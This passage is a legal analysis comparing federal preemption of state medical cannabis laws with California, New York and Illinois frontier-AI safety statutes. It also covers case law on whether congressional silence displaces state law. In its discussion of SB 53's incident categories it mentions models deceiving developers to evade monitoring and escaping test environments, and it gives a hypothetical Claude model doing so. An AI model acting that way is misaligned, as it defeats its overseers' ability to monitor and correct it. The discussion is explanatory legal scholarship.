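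Two years later, in *Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the CSA preempted part of Oregon's medical cannabis act. A steel company had let a temporary worker go after he disclosed that he used medical cannabis, though he did not use it at work. Oregon's disability law required employers to reasonably accommodate disabled workers, but it did not protect people who were using illegal drugs unless state law authorized the use. The worker's claim therefore depended on a provision of the act that authorized patients to use cannabis.

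The majority applied the obstacle test. It reasoned that Oregon had affirmatively permitted what Congress had prohibited, so the CSA preempted the authorization. Without the authorization, the worker's cannabis use counted as illegal and the company had no duty to accommodate him. The court distinguished the authorization from the parts of the act that exempted patients from state criminal liability. It left those exemptions in place, so Oregon did not have to start punishing patients. Two justices dissented. They thought that authorizing conduct was much the same as exempting it from punishment, and that neither prevented federal officials from enforcing the CSA.

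The Michigan Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Ter Beek v. City of Wyoming* (2014). The zoning code of Wyoming, a city in Michigan, prohibited any land use that violated federal law. John Ter Beek, a registered patient who wanted to grow and use cannabis at home, sued the city, citing Michigan's medical cannabis act, which protected patients from penalties "in any manner." The city argued that the CSA preempted this protection.

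A unanimous court disagreed. It found that the city could comply with both laws, because the CSA did not require it to punish Ter Beek and the state act did not require anyone to use cannabis. The court also found that the act's immunity did not obstruct federal purposes, because it applied only to state and local penalties and left federal officers free to enforce the CSA. The court instead held the city's ordinance invalid because it conflicted with the state act.

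The Oregon and Michigan decisions differ partly because Ter Beek wanted protection from a penalty that his state's law prohibited, while the Oregon worker wanted to use the state's permission to impose a duty on a private company. That makes the Oregon result easier to understand, but its distinction between authorizing and exempting has become harder to defend since 2018. In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state authorizes an activity whenever it repeals a ban on it, and used legal cannabis sales as a passing example of conduct "pursuant to" state law. But the Court was interpreting a word in the betting statute and did not address how the CSA affects state cannabis laws.

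A state runs a greater risk of preemption when it orders someone to handle the drug. After California prosecutors dropped a possession charge against Felix Kha, a patient, a court told the Garden Grove police to return his cannabis. The city argued that this would make its officers violate the CSA. A California appeals court rejected that argument in 2007, relying partly on a CSA provision that shields officers who are lawfully enforcing drug laws. In *People v. Crouse* (2017), a divided Colorado Supreme Court decided the same issue the other way. Colorado's constitution required police to return cannabis to acquitted patients. The majority held that returning it was distribution, a federal crime, so an officer could not obey both laws. It held that the shield did not apply because an officer who commits a federal crime is not lawfully enforcing anything. This was a positive conflict even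 on the narrow reading of section 903. The ruling removed the duty to return the drug but did not affect patients' exemption from state punishment.

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the CSA preempts a state's legalization of cannabis. Nebraska and Oklahoma sued Colorado, complaining that cannabis from its new recreational market was crossing their borders, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Lower courts have mostly sided with the states on exemptions from punishment, and their reasoning is strong. Federal supremacy allowed patients to be punished in federal court, but it did not repeal the state law that protected them from state prosecution.

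### Who enforces the federal ban

A state exemption is valuable to patients because state and local police make the overwhelming majority of cannabis arrests. The DEA has only a few thousand agents to deal with every illegal drug. When a state removes its own penalties and its police stop making arrests, the federal ban remains, but most of the officers who used to enforce cannabis prohibition no longer do. *Printz* bars Congress from ordering them to enforce the federal ban.

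*The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the federal government has mostly let states carry out their own cannabis laws, and that federal officers have concentrated on criminal networks in the illicit trade. The DEA still maintains that growing, possessing and trafficking cannabis are federal crimes regardless of state law.

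Such restraint is a policy that an administration can change. In 2013 the Justice Department advised prosecutors to focus on harms such as sales to minors and profits for criminal gangs in states that regulated cannabis effectively. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew that advice in January 2018, but state legalization laws stayed in force.

The federal ban also affects businesses that no prosecutor charges. Section 280E of the federal tax code denies ordinary business deductions to companies that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs, so a licensed cannabis shop can owe tax on money it spent on rent and wages. Banks that serve these businesses face special reporting requirements.

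### The spending rider and United States v. McIntosh

The businesses in *Canna Provisions* cited a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, that dates from fiscal year 2015. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed section 531 of Public Law 119-74 as the rider's latest version.

The rider protects states that are implementing their own medical cannabis laws, so it plainly stops the Justice Department from suing a state to block its program. It was less clear whether the rider also protected patients and suppliers. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered ten cases from California and Washington in which people facing federal cannabis charges asked judges to halt spending on their prosecutions. The government argued that charging private individuals did not prevent a state from implementing its law.

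The court disagreed. A state gives its medical cannabis law practical effect by letting certain people use, grow or supply the drug without punishment, and the Justice Department prevents that when it prosecutes them. The defendants were entitled to hearings on whether they had obeyed state law, but the protection applied only if they had strictly complied with every condition. In *United States v. Bilodeau* (2022), a case from Maine, the First Circuit thought this standard too demanding because it would expose people to federal prosecution over small, unintended mistakes. It still refused to protect defendants who had used their medical paperwork as cover for illegal sales.

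The Ninth Circuit warned that the rider did not make medical cannabis legal under federal law. Congress could restore the funding at any time, and prosecutors could then charge people for earlier conduct, generally for up to five years after it took place. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that the rider limits enforcement while in effect but does not remove criminal liability.

The rider also weakens the argument that the CSA had preempted state medical cannabis laws all along, because Congress would have had little reason to protect states that were implementing laws it considered void. It shows that later Congresses treated the state laws as being in effect, although a temporary limit on spending cannot settle what a 1970 statute means.

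### State laws and federal rescheduling in 2026

The Congressional Research Service counted 40 states with comprehensive medical cannabis programs as of March 1, 2026, far more than when the Court decided *Raich*. Another eight allowed only products low in THC, the drug's main intoxicating compound. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had legalized recreational use, including California, where voters approved it in 2016. No state had reversed its legalization.

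On November 3, 2026, Massachusetts voters rejected a measure to end the state's recreational cannabis market and its permission to grow cannabis at home, with 75.6 percent voting against it in the count shown in NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). The same day, voters in Idaho, which has no medical cannabis program, turned down a separate attempt to restrict legalization, according to Law360's *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures*.

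Federal law has begun to move closer to state law. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an order moving two categories of cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III, which has looser controls and is for drugs with accepted medical uses. The categories are cannabis in medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and cannabis covered by a state medical license. The order took effect on April 28, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026).

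Rescheduling a drug normally requires a long rulemaking process. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, avoided it by relying on a provision of the CSA that lets the attorney general schedule drugs to meet treaty obligations. The order makes state licensing part of the federal system. A business with a state medical license can apply to register with the DEA and, once registered, can handle medical cannabis without violating the CSA. Patients can buy it with the certificates that states already use in place of prescriptions. The tax rule on deductions also no longer applies to licensed medical businesses.

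The order does not resolve every federal problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that a separate federal law prohibits putting unapproved drugs into interstate commerce, and the FDA has never approved cannabis itself. The DEA also does not register every business that applies. In late October it began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries in seven states, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*. It had also turned down businesses in at least six states and Washington, D.C., according to Angell (2026) in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*, published by Marijuana Moment.

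A proposal to move all cannabis to Schedule III is still pending. A hearing was due to begin on June 29, and the DEA and the proposal's opponents had filed their final briefs by early November, but the judge had not issued a decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Even if the proposal succeeds, recreational cannabis will remain illegal under federal law, which allows Schedule III drugs only for medical use.

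The April order does not seem to help patients in Monson's position. It applies to cannabis under a state medical license and keeps unlicensed bulk cannabis in Schedule I, so a patient who grows a few plants at home without a license still appears to be committing a federal crime. The spending rider may keep federal prosecutors from charging her as long as Congress renews it, and California's exemption protects her from state charges either way.

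## What do state frontier-AI laws require, and how do they differ from a drug exemption?

California's Compassionate Use Act lifts a state punishment for growing marijuana, but it doesn't require patients like Diane Monson to do anything. California's frontier-AI statute, by contrast, requires certain companies to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties from the largest of these companies if they don't comply.

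Three states have enacted frontier-AI statutes: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (with a rewrite in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. Most of the statutes' definitions match almost word for word. Other state AI laws, such as California's on disclosing training data and Colorado's on discrimination, don't single out the most capable models, so they are not frontier-AI statutes.

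### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and then convened a group of experts to work out a different approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025, an analysis for lawmakers). Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

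The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer and must comply with the law. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

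The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people would fall outside the definition, as does lawful activity of the federal government.

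Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is the company's own plan for managing these risks. The act lists ten topics for the plan, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) from theft. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

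The act does not specify how safe a model must be or require state approval before a model's release. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and California holds it to them. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, it breaks California law by releasing a model without that test. A competitor that never promised such tests would not break the law by releasing an untested model, provided that its framework honestly describes how it uses outside evaluators.

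Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only give basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

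Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes SB 53 as, by most accounts, a light-touch law, because it requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. The legislature found that the major developers had such frameworks but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. For a company with a good framework, the main change is therefore the new penalty for breaking or misdescribing it.

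Incident reports have deadlines. A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
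- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. On a plain reading of the act, a developer would not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage was modest and the model did not deceive its developer.

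The act's whistleblower rules, which are in the state Labor Code, protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer may not stop such an employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish the employee for doing so. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

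Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident violates the act but faces no civil penalty under that section. Employees can bring their own whistleblower cases against a frontier developer of any size.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed the amendment that made those changes. Both dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one very close to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

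The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and requires the same framework and transparency report. Its deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A first violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The act has no whistleblower section.

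New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and gave the office power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. The act comes closest to a ban in barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid their share of its costs. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

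Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency rules. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must see unredacted documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The act also includes a 72-hour incident deadline, whistleblower protections and a filing requirement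 like New York's.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws together essentially a national framework. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, and developers based elsewhere must also comply if the laws cover their models. The national effect comes from business practice, since a company that sells one model across the country will usually write one framework for it. That effect may matter to a court deciding whether the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, but it does not make them federal law.

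California may soon go further. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that on September 18 the governor told state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18 the state published recommendations under which California would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing. The state could also order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not law, but if the legislature adopted them, California would decide what counts as safe enough, a decision SB 53 leaves to the companies.

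### Models below the compute threshold

All three laws define a frontier model by how much computing went into training it, regardless of what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In July, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models were above that threshold.

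The statutes count the computing used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in all, so the finished model is covered even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. The statutes do not mention computing used to generate training data with another model. Kaplan's models are outside the definition only if his figures include everything the statutes count.

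Even if most Claude models fall below SB 53's training-compute threshold, Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained one model above it, as Kaplan's "most" implies. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But nearly all of SB 53's duties apply to frontier models. The framework has to cover them, the transparency report is due when the company releases one, and the internal-use summaries and incident reports cover them too. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model below the threshold, however capable, without a transparency report. If that model deceived the company's engineers to escape monitoring, the act would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. Anthropic may well go on publishing safety documents for such models, but California could not penalize it under SB 53 for stopping.

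For its whistleblower rules alone, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, with no compute threshold. An Anthropic employee who handles critical safety incidents and reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model is therefore still protected in California. The Illinois act defines the same risk by reference to frontier models throughout, so it does not protect reports of danger from smaller models. A company that kept every model it trained below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, so even California's whistleblower rules would not apply to it.

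California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to align them with any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. Only the legislature can adopt these updates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold and had removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust the definitions. That provision might have let California update the definitions for more efficient training without a new statute.

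### What the statutes say about federal law

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats that as compliance with its own incident-reporting section. The developer must still provide the framework and the transparency report.

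A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standard has violated the California act. Because a guidance document qualifies, California could enforce a standard that is only advisory under federal law. New York has almost the same provision, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.

Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy its entire act by following a federal measure that requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Congress has not passed such a law. If it did, developers who followed it would be relieved of the state duties without a court having to find preemption.

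Near its end, SB 53 also says that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." This provision concedes only what the Supremacy Clause already requires, though a company might cite it as an admission that California's law is subordinate. It affects only the parts of the act that a federal law preempts. New York's act has no such provision but would still yield to a valid, conflicting federal law. Both acts tell courts to keep the remaining valid parts if one part is held invalid.

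California concedes more to the federal government in the other provision. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. California might have argued that an agency cannot cancel a state duty by signing a contract, since a contract is not an act of Congress, but it chose not to. If a defense agency buys a model under terms that forbid publishing certain test results, the developer can keep those results secret.

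SB 53 also overrides rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois likewise reserves the subject to the state. As a result, a developer faces one set of such rules per state rather than one per city.

### Lifting a ban and adding a duty

The cannabis exemption and SB 53 are both California laws on subjects where Congress has power, but they have little else in common. If a federal court declared SB 53 void, developers would no longer owe California a safety framework or incident reports, which is what an opponent of the law would want. Voiding the Compassionate Use Act would remove patients' protection from California's own ban, but it would give the federal government no new officers and no new power over patients, whom it could already prosecute.

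Another difference is that Raich and Monson were breaking a federal statute and needed protection from it. SB 53 does not permit anything that federal law forbids. A developer that publishes a safety framework breaks no federal law by doing so, and therefore has no need to challenge Congress's power in court. An AI case would resemble *Raich* if, for example, Congress banned training models above a certain size and a state then declared such training legal within its borders. *Raich* suggests that a company relying on the state law would lose if it argued that the state's permission put it beyond Congress's reach.

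Another difference is that a developer can do everything SB 53 requires without breaking federal law, whereas a patient can obey both governments only by giving up cannabis, which makes the state exemption useless to her. For developers, a conflict would most likely come from a federal duty of secrecy, but the act allows redactions and has a provision on federal contracts, which address much of that problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the December 2025 executive order itself acknowledges that no federal regulatory framework for AI exists, which makes it hard to claim that state laws conflict with one.

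California protected cannabis patients by having its police stop arresting them, but a frontier-AI law depends on state officials to receive incident reports, read companies' frameworks and take companies to court. That makes the law easier to block. A judge could remove most of SB 53's force by forbidding California's attorney general to enforce its penalties, while no comparable order could make state police start arresting cannabis patients.

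A company has to go to court to get such an order, however. Ropes & Gray explains that a developer could sue the responsible state official in advance if it faces a credible threat of enforcement, or wait for the state to sue and argue preemption in its defense. Until a court strikes the state law down, the developer has to comply. Developers who ignore a frontier-AI statute because they expect it to fall therefore risk state penalties if it survives, whereas patients who rely on a state drug exemption risk federal prosecution while the legal questions stay open.

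The anti-commandeering rule protects the cannabis exemption much better than it protects SB 53. Congress cannot make California punish patients again, so the exemption is hard for Congress to remove, although it is of limited use to the people who rely on it. The rule would also stop Congress from making California's officials run a federal AI program. But Congress can regulate AI developers directly, and its rules would override a state law that conflicted with them. So although SB 53 binds developers in full today, Congress could displace it with an ordinary statute.

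The distinction between permission and duty is not absolute. States that license cannabis shops also require them to track and label what they sell, so a state can permit and regulate the same business. New York's filing requirement forbids large developers to operate a frontier model until they have filed. In both cases, one can ask of each provision separately whether it removes or imposes a state restriction.

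### Where Raich and SB 53 belong

That question, combined with what federal law does on the same subject, gives six possible situations.

| | Federal law forbids the conduct | Federal law sets its own standard | Federal law is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permits | The state won't punish the conduct, but federal officers can. *Raich*: home-grown medical cannabis in California. | People must meet the federal standard, whatever the state allows. Example: state-licensed medical cannabis since April 2026. | The conduct is lawful. Example: betting at New Jersey racetracks after *Murphy*. |
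| State restricts | Both bans usually apply, and either government can prosecute. Example: cannabis in Idaho. | The result depends on the federal statute. State rules may exceed a federal floor but not a federal ceiling. Example: state rules on airline fare advertising, which lost. | The state law binds unless the Constitution itself forbids it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. |

*Raich* involved a federal ban and a state exemption, whereas SB 53 imposes a state duty where no federal rule exists. The Court held in *Raich* that Congress may enforce its own ban even against people whom a state has chosen not to punish. That holding does not settle how a judge should treat a state duty that no federal rule contradicts.

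A law can move from one cell to another without the state amending it. Medical cannabis sold under a state license moved one column to the right when the Justice Department rescheduled it in April 2026. SB 53 would move one column to the left if Congress set safety standards for frontier models, and its survival would then depend on whether Congress let states impose stricter requirements.

The "silent" column also needs careful reading, because Congress can pass broad statutes on business practices or communications and still be silent about frontier safety. Opponents of state AI laws have a reason to argue that one of those older statutes already covers the subject, since that would move SB 53 out of the cell where it is safest from preemption. They would still have to find a provision in that statute that conflicts with SB 53.

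## Can silence from Congress displace a state law?

A developer who can't find a federal provision that conflicts with SB 53 could argue that Congress's silence itself displaces the law. Congress has known about frontier AI for years and has debated many bills to regulate it. If it passed none of them, the developer might say, it must have wanted the industry left alone, and states must respect that choice.

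Oil companies, an engine maker and a mining company have made versions of this argument to the Supreme Court, and all lost. In the oil case, though, the Court described a situation in which a gap in federal law can displace state rules.

### Isla Petroleum and the expired price controls

During the 1973 oil crisis, Congress told the president to regulate the pricing and distribution of petroleum products and barred state rules that conflicted with the president's. Puerto Rico suspended its own price controls. The president's authority expired on September 30, 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico taxed oil refiners, prohibited wholesalers from passing the tax on to retailers, and capped wholesalers' profit margins.

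Several oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had taken control of petroleum pricing in 1973 and never given it up. They said the end of price controls had replaced federal regulation with a federally mandated free market, which Puerto Rico could not interfere with. Two lower courts agreed.

In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court reversed without dissent, applying the same test to Puerto Rico's law that it would apply to a state's. Justice Scalia accepted that Congress can create a free market that states must leave alone, but said it must do so clearly. The companies could point only to an expired program and some remarks in the legislative history. Members of Congress may well have hoped for a free market, Scalia wrote, but "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws." He concluded that federal preemption requires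 a constitutional text or a federal statute.

The United States had sided with Puerto Rico, arguing in its brief that only an operative federal statute can preempt state law. Scalia borrowed an image from the brief, writing that the repeal had not left "a preemptive grin without a statutory cat."

A frontier-AI developer would have a weaker case than the oil companies did, because the companies could point to eight years of detailed federal controls and a clause that had once displaced state rules. Congress has never created a program like that for frontier models. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but Congress enacted neither action.

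### When a gap counts as a decision

Scalia left one exception, for a comprehensive federal scheme that deliberately leaves part of its field without controls. A court may infer that Congress wanted that part to stay unregulated, and the inference then rests on "inaction joined with action."

Scalia's example was a Mississippi rule that required natural gas pipeline companies to buy gas proportionately from all the owners who shared a source. The Court held in 1986 that federal law preempted the rule, even though Congress had removed such purchases from the federal energy regulator's control in 1978. Congress had kept a comprehensive scheme for natural gas and had loosened it to give the market a larger part in setting supply and price.

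The Court drew a similar inference about immigration in 2012, when it struck down Arizona's ban on unauthorized immigrants seeking work. Federal law punished employers for hiring such workers but did not make working a crime. The Court inferred that Congress had considered and rejected criminal penalties for the workers.

To apply this reasoning to SB 53, a court would first have to find a comprehensive federal scheme, and the candidates are weak. The Commerce Department restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. Federal consumer-protection law bars companies from deceiving customers about any product, including AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and directs a standards agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. None of these laws specifies how a developer must manage catastrophic risk or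 when it must report an incident. Rubenstein quotes a 2025 report in which the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI.

The voluntary framework is probably a developer's best evidence for preemption, because Congress considered how to manage AI risk and chose guidance over binding rules. But Congress made only the federal framework voluntary and did not say that state rules must be voluntary. SB 53 builds on this kind of guidance by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety plans.

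*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) makes it even harder to treat scattered federal rules as a scheme. A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill in Virginia, where state law prohibits uranium mining. The federal Atomic Energy Act applies only after uranium leaves the ground, when it regulates almost every step, including milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste. The company argued that Virginia's real aim was to prevent milling and waste storage, and that the ban frustrated Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power.

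Virginia won *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought courts should generally look at what a state has done, not why. He also refused to let unstated federal purposes override state law. He reasoned that members of Congress often want different things when they vote for a bill, and that a judge who enforces one of those wishes may undo the compromise that got the bill passed.

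In Virginia Uranium v. Warren (2019), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for three justices, thought some of the lead opinion went further than the case required, but she also found no conflict between Virginia's uranium mining ban and federal law. Congress had left mining on private land unregulated, so in her view there was no federal balance for Virginia to upset.

Export controls on chips regulate an activity close to model training, much as milling rules regulate an activity close to mining, but they do not make training itself a federal subject.

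Chief Justice Roberts's dissent suggests how a developer might still challenge a state law. He argued that a state may not regulate a subject open to it in order to control one that Congress has reserved for the federal government. For example, if Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over the safety of AI in nuclear plants, a state might not be able to regulate those systems through a law on model training. This argument applies only where Congress has reserved a subject, and it has not reserved frontier safety.

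The mining company also warned about the effect of all 50 states banning mining. Ginsburg answered that uranium could still come from federal land and other sources that state bans couldn't reach. AI developers have no similar way around state laws, since they want to sell in every state. Their objection to the combined burden of these laws has some force as a policy argument, but in a preemption case that burden matters only if it obstructs a purpose found in a federal statute.

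### When an agency decides not to regulate

Federal silence can also follow careful study. In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker, Mercury Marine, in an Illinois court, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which sets federal safety standards for boats, had considered requiring guards and decided against it in 1990.

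That decision followed an 18-month study by an advisory subcommittee, which found that guards might prevent cuts but could increase injuries from blunt impact, that they reduced power and speed, and that no simple design suited every boat. The Illinois Supreme Court treated the Coast Guard's decision as equivalent to a federal ruling that no such requirement was appropriate, and held that federal law barred the lawsuit.

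The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Justice Stevens wrote that the Coast Guard had found only that the available data did not justify a federal requirement, not that states should stay out of the matter or that propeller guards were unsafe. He contrasted this with the 2000 car-safety case, in which federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice among several kinds of restraint, so a lawsuit demanding airbags would have defeated the federal plan.

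SB 53 should therefore survive if a federal agency studied frontier models and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify binding safety standards. The result could be different if an agency with authority from Congress found that publishing safety plans helped attackers, and the agency gave developers a right to keep those plans secret. SB 53's publication duty would then conflict with a federal rule.

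Mercury Marine also argued that manufacturers need one national standard. Stevens agreed that uniformity mattered to the industry but found this interest "not unyielding" and held that it did not justify displacing lawsuits that compensate victims. AI companies make the same argument against differing state laws, and *Sprietsma* suggests that an interest in uniformity is not enough by itself to preempt them.

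The decision is limited because Sprietsma's husband relied on common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. This let him avoid a clause in the boat-safety act that expressly barred state safety regulations that were not identical to federal ones. In 1971 the secretary of transportation had assumed that this clause would void state boat regulations even where no federal regulation existed, and exempted existing state regulations to keep them in force. Congress can therefore make an agency's inaction displace state rules by writing a clause to that effect, but it has written none for frontier AI.

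### Federal priorities without a federal law

The Supreme Court case *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) involved three men who were not authorized to work in the United States and had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs. Kansas convicted them under its identity-theft and false-document laws. They argued, among other things, that only federal officials should decide whether to prosecute immigrants for using a false identity to get work, because state prosecutions could upset federal priorities.

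Five justices rejected the argument. Justice Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers." He also quoted Justice Gorsuch's statement in a 2019 opinion that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to preempt a state law. Only three justices had joined that opinion, but Alito's quotation gave the line majority support.

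According to a SCOTUSblog analysis, *Garcia* limited or rejected the part of the Court's reasoning in the 2012 Arizona case that relied on federal enforcement priorities. If that is right, it is now harder to preempt a state law by pointing to what federal officials want.

Under *Garcia*, a belief among federal officials that the country needs light regulation to keep its lead in AI doesn't displace a state law unless Congress has put that belief into a statute or authorized someone to act on it. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies the same principle to state AI laws. It adds that states have often regulated new problems before Congress set national standards, as happened with environmental and consumer protection.

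### What the rejected AI bills mean

According to Rubenstein, Congress considered dozens of AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none that regulated AI in the private market. Bills fail for many reasons. Some members may have opposed all regulation, while others may have wanted stricter rules or thought the states were doing enough. A developer might argue that Congress chose to leave the industry free, but under *Isla Petroleum* judges don't have to guess at Congress's reasons, because none of these views became law.

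Defenders of state laws can also cite a failed bill. Hung argues that the Senate preserved the states' role when it rejected the moratorium in 2025. That is right as a description of politics, but the vote gave the states no new legal authority. One chamber cannot make law by rejecting a proposal, and a later Congress may pass what this one refused. A court also would not treat the vote as permission for states to burden interstate commerce, because Congress must make such permission unmistakably clear in a law it enacts.

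The moratorium better illustrates *Isla Petroleum*. It would have openly created the arrangement that the oil companies claimed Congress had created by implication. Its supporters tried to do this by statute, as Scalia said Congress must.

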